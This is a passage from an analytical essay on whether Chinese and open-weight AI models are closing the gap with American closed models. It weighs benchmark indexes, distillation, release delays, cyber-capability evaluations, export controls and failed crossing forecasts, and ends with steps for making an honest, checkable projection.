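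scaling01 finds that the leading Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, even after correcting for the index's upper limit. This timing doesn't settle the matter either, because distillation is only one possible reason. Another is that following is easier than leading, since the leader has already shown which ideas work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists copying others' innovations, which doesn't require using their models' outputs, among the ways a laboratory with less computing power can keep up.

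Distillation has probably shortened the Chinese lag, but nobody has shown by how many months. Lambert doubts the effect can easily be measured that way.

### Whether a copied skill counts less

For most purposes, it doesn't matter how a model learned to do a task. This is true both for a company that wants an agent to fix its software and for a defender worried about attacks. If K3.1 Pro can do a task that Claude could do in September, the gap on that task has closed.

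A skill copied through distillation would count for less if it only worked on tasks like the copied examples. The model would then do well on familiar benchmarks and badly on new ones, the pattern that private tests are designed to detect. Anthropic's own research suggests that copied reasoning carries over to other subjects, even ones the collected exchanges hardly mention. If so, distillation produces a real gain in general ability, and a chart should show it.

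The origin of a skill matters more when people use the chart to judge how strong a laboratory is on its own. A laboratory that relies on a teacher model has to wait for that model to become available, and it could slow down if it lost access. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worse for independent laboratories than for big technology companies. A teacher model also doesn't set a firm upper limit on its student. Interconnects points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, probably because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it.

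### Models that laboratories have not released

Progression charts leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced it and gave access only to selected organisations. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after staff got their version of Mythos Preview.

Delays on both sides affect the gap:

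true lag = charted lag + Western delay − Chinese delay

If a chart shows a three-month lag, but the Western model was released four months after it was finished and the Chinese model one month after, the true lag is six months. If both were released four months after they were finished, the true lag is three months, as charted.

The correction changes Kimi K3's lag much more on the Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI. Mythos Preview would very likely have scored above K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, since Fable 5 did and scaling01 puts the two Claude models about level on the ECI. Counting from 24 February raises K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index from 37 days to 142, or 4.7 months. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's level in early March, so the lag grows by only nine days, also to 4.7 months. Much of the difference between K3's uncorrected lags on the two indexes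 therefore comes from when Anthropic chose to release a model.

Both corrected figures are still rough. The February version of Mythos Preview may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, and outsiders don't know how long Moonshot held K3 before its launch.

Release delays also affected earlier models. GPT-4 had a 218-day wait, and correcting for it would make the Chinese lag of 2023 and 2024 even longer than the 14 months on the chart. Unreleased models therefore justify adding something to today's gap, but they are a poor explanation for why the gap has shrunk since then, unless the American delay has grown relative to the Chinese one.

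scaling01 made a stronger claim in July. The essay argued that American laboratories were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty, and that nobody would talk of catching up if Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 were already out. Both models were out by September and did reopen the gap, though not for long, since K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index 52 days after Fable 5.1's release.

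### The case that the narrowing is real

Many people choose Chinese models for their work, where they have reason to care about more than benchmark scores. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in scientific papers that relied on a single model family. Among papers from 2026 that used several families, 62.1% included Alibaba's Qwen. In 2025 CAISI, which was otherwise critical of DeepSeek, noted a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models.

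This shows that the models are useful, but it is weaker evidence about the gap to the closed frontier. Scientists often need weights that they can inspect or modify, which rules out GPT and Claude whatever their quality. Price also matters. In late 2025, gleech put Chinese models' share of OpenRouter, where customers can easily switch between open and closed models, at 19%. Legal worries and habit can also keep companies from using a good Chinese model, so low adoption doesn't prove low ability.

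Blind comparisons by users are a fairer test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July, K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena, where people vote on models' answers. K3 also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking. Because users supply the requests, developers can't memorise them, but they can still train for the style that voters like. Building an attractive page is also a small part of software work.

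The Chinese results are more impressive given China's smaller share of computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%. The closed models' lead had not grown by mid-2026, which Lambert finds surprising. American laboratories' five-to-one advantage in computing might have been expected to widen it. Distillation may partly explain why it didn't, but Lambert doesn't expect the loss of distillation to be decisive.

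The best evidence that the gap has really narrowed comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute made both measurements itself, and it used a 70-task subset of its hacking tasks so that it could compare results over time.

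On those tasks, with five attempts each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. This held at every level of difficulty, from novice to expert. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. The institute thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

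The lag was longer in the simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

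Training for a public test is unlikely to explain these results, but they cover only hacking. The open models had also not yet matched the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, the next model tested on the network attack, got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average in the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, but fell well short of the best American models.

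## Projecting the gap forward

Even if the gap has really narrowed, it may not keep narrowing. Predicting when the two groups' trend lines will cross requires assuming that both groups keep improving at their recent rates, that the test stays the same, and that nobody introduces a new kind of model. Each assumption has failed at least once since 2024.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, show how much a new kind of model can speed up progress. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first ones came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the slower rate, the frontier would have risen from o1-mini's score of 137 to about 142 in August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 150.

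Frontier progress sped up again in the autumn of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's score would have reached about 168 by then. Even if Chinese laboratories had kept to their own trend, the gap would have been about six points wider than projected.

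The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has changed its tests repeatedly since July, so forecasts based on the July version may never be strictly testable. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), version 5 gives unpublished questions 60% of the weight and complex agent tasks 55%. On 8 December, the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, because the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Huxiu also contrasts the 18-point gap with a four-point gap in January, but the January figure comes from an older version of the index.

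If MiniMax-M4 was the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored at most 47, which put it at least 18 points behind Fable 5.2. EconoTimes' figure of 11 to 12 points, from four days earlier, was probably out of date.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, projected in *Prediction* that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December 2026. Dborin made the projection about six months earlier by drawing a straight line through the backward-looking gap on the Intelligence Index and finding where it reached zero. That gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024.

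Raschka found that on that day Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index and the best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Open models were also behind on the Intelligence Index, so the forecast was wrong on both indexes.

Dborin had doubted it himself. When he repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. Coding could therefore do little more to narrow the gap unless open models took the lead.

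The ECI doesn't show the gap between open and closed models narrowing either. Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about 7 points in October 2025 and later at 8 points.

### The forecasts for an ECI of 161

In a July essay, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, whose ECI score scaling01 estimated at 161. The projected gaps are counted from the model's launch on 7 April 2026.

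| Trend line | Reaches 161 | 90% interval | Months after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 11.0 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 8.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 8.8 |

The central dates are inconsistent, because if Moonshot reaches 161 in December, Chinese models as a group do too, not in March. The national line probably gives a later date because it includes older releases from a period of slower progress.

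The intervals are also too narrow. They are calculated as if Mythos Preview's score were exactly 161, but scaling01's 90% interval for it runs from 158 to 166. At Moonshot's rate of 13.8 points a year, those eight points take seven months. The dates don't account for release schedules either. K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after Kimi K3, and another 99 days would put Moonshot's next release on 30 January. Moonshot's trend line could therefore reach 161 in December even if the company releases no new model that month.

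K3.1 Pro's ECI would show whether Moonshot has already reached the target. Without it, Moonshot's earlier models allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2 Thinking at 145.6, K2.5 at 148.2 and K2.6 at 151.6, and scaling01's preliminary score for K3 is 155.5. A line fitted to these four scores reaches 159 on 23 October, the day K3.1 Pro came out.

The Progress Index suggests a slightly higher ECI for K3.1 Pro, which beat Claude Fable 5 on that index. Estimates of Fable 5's ECI range from 160 to 162.5. But the Progress Index may overrate Moonshot's models. The first closed model to match K3 on it came out on 23 April, the release date of GPT-5.5, whose ECI is almost three points higher than K3's. K3.1 Pro's ECI is therefore probably within a few points of 161.

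If it did reach 161, it got there 15 days before Moonshot's interval began and more than four months before the central date for China, so the forecasts were too slow. If it fell short, Moonshot's forecast is still open until late February. Fable 5.2 is already 13 points above the target, so Chinese models can reach Mythos Preview's level on schedule and still fall further behind the frontier.

### Why one index predicts a crossing and the other doesn't

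The same essay projects that Chinese models will pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI, because scaling01 found a steeper trend line for Chinese models than for American ones only on the Artificial Analysis index.

Its advantage there was modest. scaling01 fits S-curves to that index. These curves become straight lines when the scores are converted to log-odds, so the formula used for the Vending-Bench 2 crossing applies. With a lag of 2.89 months and a crossing about 16 months away, the Chinese line must be about 18% steeper than the American one (2.89 / 0.18 ≈ 16).

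The fitted lag on the ECI was 6.08 months, so even if Chinese laboratories had been improving 18% faster than Western ones, they would have needed 34 months to close it. But they had no such advantage. Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, while Anthropic was gaining 25, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview.

Much of this difference probably comes from what each index tests. The Artificial Analysis index gives heavy weight to agent and coding tasks, and Dborin's results show how quickly open models had caught up on coding. The ECI also includes hard mathematics, where K3 did poorly. The LessWrong post *On Kimi K3* points out that K3's preliminary ECI was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Its Artificial Analysis score, by contrast, looked like a possible break in trend.

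Crossing dates also depend on which laboratories the forecaster compares. On the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's trend line was projected to overtake Anthropic's in February 2027, well before the national lines cross. Picking the fastest laboratory after seeing the results tends to select a lucky one, and scaling01 lists this bias among the possible reasons for the apparent catch-up. With the best Chinese model 18 points behind Anthropic's in December, a crossing in February looks very unlikely.

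### A gap that opens and closes

SemiAnalysis rejects a single trend line and instead divides the history of language models into three eras. In its account, each era begins when a leading laboratory develops a new kind of model and jumps ahead, and the others then work out how it was done and close the gap. Each era has its own tests, and a model's composite score is its average across them, with each test scaled so that the era's best result is 100.

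| Era | Tests | First closed model | Open model that passed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo (75.7) | Llama 3.1 405B (86), July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | Harder tests, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (78), May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (56.3), April 2026 | 4.8 months |

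The 17 months run from March 2023, when GPT-3.5 Turbo launched for developers. SemiAnalysis concludes that open models catch up with the first closed model of each new era in half the time it took in the previous one, though closed laboratories have usually released better models by then.

The choice of that first model matters a great deal. SemiAnalysis starts the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because most experts do, but GPT-5.2, from around the same time, scored higher on the same tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is 71% of the previous era's time, compared with 56% for Opus 4.5.

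The effect on a forecast is much larger. A steady rate of shrinkage fitted to the three times predicts a fourth of about 2.5 months, with a 95% interval from one to seven months. With GPT-5.2 as the starting model, the prediction is 3.4 months, but the interval runs from five days to more than six years. Three points are a weak basis for a forecast, as they were for the first Chinese line on Vending-Bench 2.

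The catch-up time for the first era could also be wrong. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by ten points, so an open model that SemiAnalysis didn't include, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B from April 2024, may have passed it earlier. The leader's initial jump was also smaller in the second era. DeepSeek-R1 started 12.1 points behind, compared with 35.8 points for the best open model in the first era, so followers could have closed the second gap sooner without improving any faster.

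The leading laboratories were also releasing models more often. SemiAnalysis puts their average release interval at 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the closing times by these intervals gives 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third (3.6 with GPT-5.2). Open models were therefore no faster at closing the gap relative to the leaders' release schedule, though each release may bring less progress when releases are more frequent.

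The three cases support the idea that gaps open and close, and that followers can copy a new kind of model within months. They are too few to establish that the catch-up time halves. SemiAnalysis also chose the eras and tests after seeing how the models had developed, which makes it easier to find a neat pattern.

Because of this cycle, a trend line fitted while followers are catching up predicts a crossing, while one fitted just after a leader's jump predicts that the gap will keep growing. The widening in autumn 2026 could be the start of a fourth era, or it could reflect only two strong American releases that Chinese laboratories haven't matched yet.

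New tests don't settle which it is. By November, SemiAnalysis had moved on to its own GDPx test, so its August composite may not be extended to later models. On Surge AI's test of coding judgement, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 50.6% and K3.1 Pro scores 16.7%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder both score 16.1%, so the gap is between Anthropic and most of its rivals, including American ones.

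### What could bend the lines

The most obvious reason Chinese progress could slow is restricted access to chips. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had used overseas data centres to run Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

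Longer intervals between releases increase the average lag even if each new model launches as close to the frontier as before. Suppose a laboratory's models are two months behind at launch and it releases one every six months. Its lag rises from two months to eight before each new release, and averages five. With yearly releases, the lag rises to 14 months and averages eight.

That example assumes each yearly release brings twice as much progress as a half-yearly one did. If each brought only as much, the laboratory would fall a further six months behind every year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls, immature domestic chips and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. This is plausible if release intervals double, but the effect depends on how many licences Washington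 grants and how quickly Chinese chips improve.

A laboratory could not rely on its old chips for long. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, roughly 60% of all capacity is less than a year old. But the rule probably won't show up in benchmark scores until well into 2027, because the developers of models released this winter had access to chips before it took effect.

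Following is easier than leading, which works in China's favour but only up to a point, because a laboratory has less to copy the closer it gets. If following explains the catch-up, the lag should level off above zero:

L(t) = L_min + (L_0 − L_min) × e^(−kt)

L_0 is the starting lag, L_min is the shortest lag a follower can reach, and k is how quickly the lag falls toward L_min. With a starting lag of 15 months, a minimum of 3 and a k of 0.1 per month, the lag falls to 6.6 months in the first year. A straight line through those two values reaches zero after 21 months, when the curve still shows a lag of 4.4 months. Dborin's line may have failed for this reason, although these figures are only illustrative.

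Funding and user feedback could also change the rates. In mid-2026, Interconnects predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories might have trouble raising funds as early as the end of 2026, and that this would show in their models three to nine months later. It also expected American companies to benefit from people using Claude Code and Codex at work, because feedback from these users can train better agents. It therefore expected the closed American laboratories to draw ahead.

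Better models can speed up research, which favours whoever has them first. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%. Chinese laboratories can also use their own models for research, but those models are weaker and the laboratories have less computing power to run them.

### Making an honest projection

None of these causes has a reliable estimate in months, so a forecaster can't simply add them to a trend line. A careful projection can still be useful if it shows its uncertainty and others can check it later.

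1. **Fix the rules before fitting anything.** Write down the index version, the groups, the release-date rule and the result that would count as a crossing. If the tester retires that version, record the forecast as unscorable instead of moving it to the new one.

2. **Give an interval, with a probability of no crossing.** Draw each model's score at random from its margin of error, refit both lines and note the crossing date, if there is one. Repeat this a few thousand times. The result might be a 30% chance of a crossing by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of none by 2030. Widen the interval for changes in trend, which the simulation leaves out.

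3. **Use several measures.** At least one should be an agent test and one a general index. If one predicts a crossing and the other doesn't, report both results instead of averaging them.

4. **Test the method on the past.** A line through Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 predicts an ECI of 154.6 on the day K3 came out, less than a point below K3's preliminary score. That is a good result, but it covers one laboratory and looks only three months ahead. It says little about a crossing more than a year away.

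5. **Refit at every release, and when an expected release doesn't come.** Adding K3 to that line moves the date on which it reaches 161 from early January 2027 to early December 2026. A long wait without a record should move the date the other way.

6. **Keep the misses, and compare them with a forecast of no change.** Andon Labs' June crossing and Dborin's December parity both belong on the list. In June, GLM-5.2 launched 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index. A forecast that open models would still be 3.4 months behind in December would have missed Raschka's figure by only about ten days. Some of that accuracy is luck, since he used a different index, but a trend line should have to beat the no-change forecast over many attempts before anyone relies on its crossing date.
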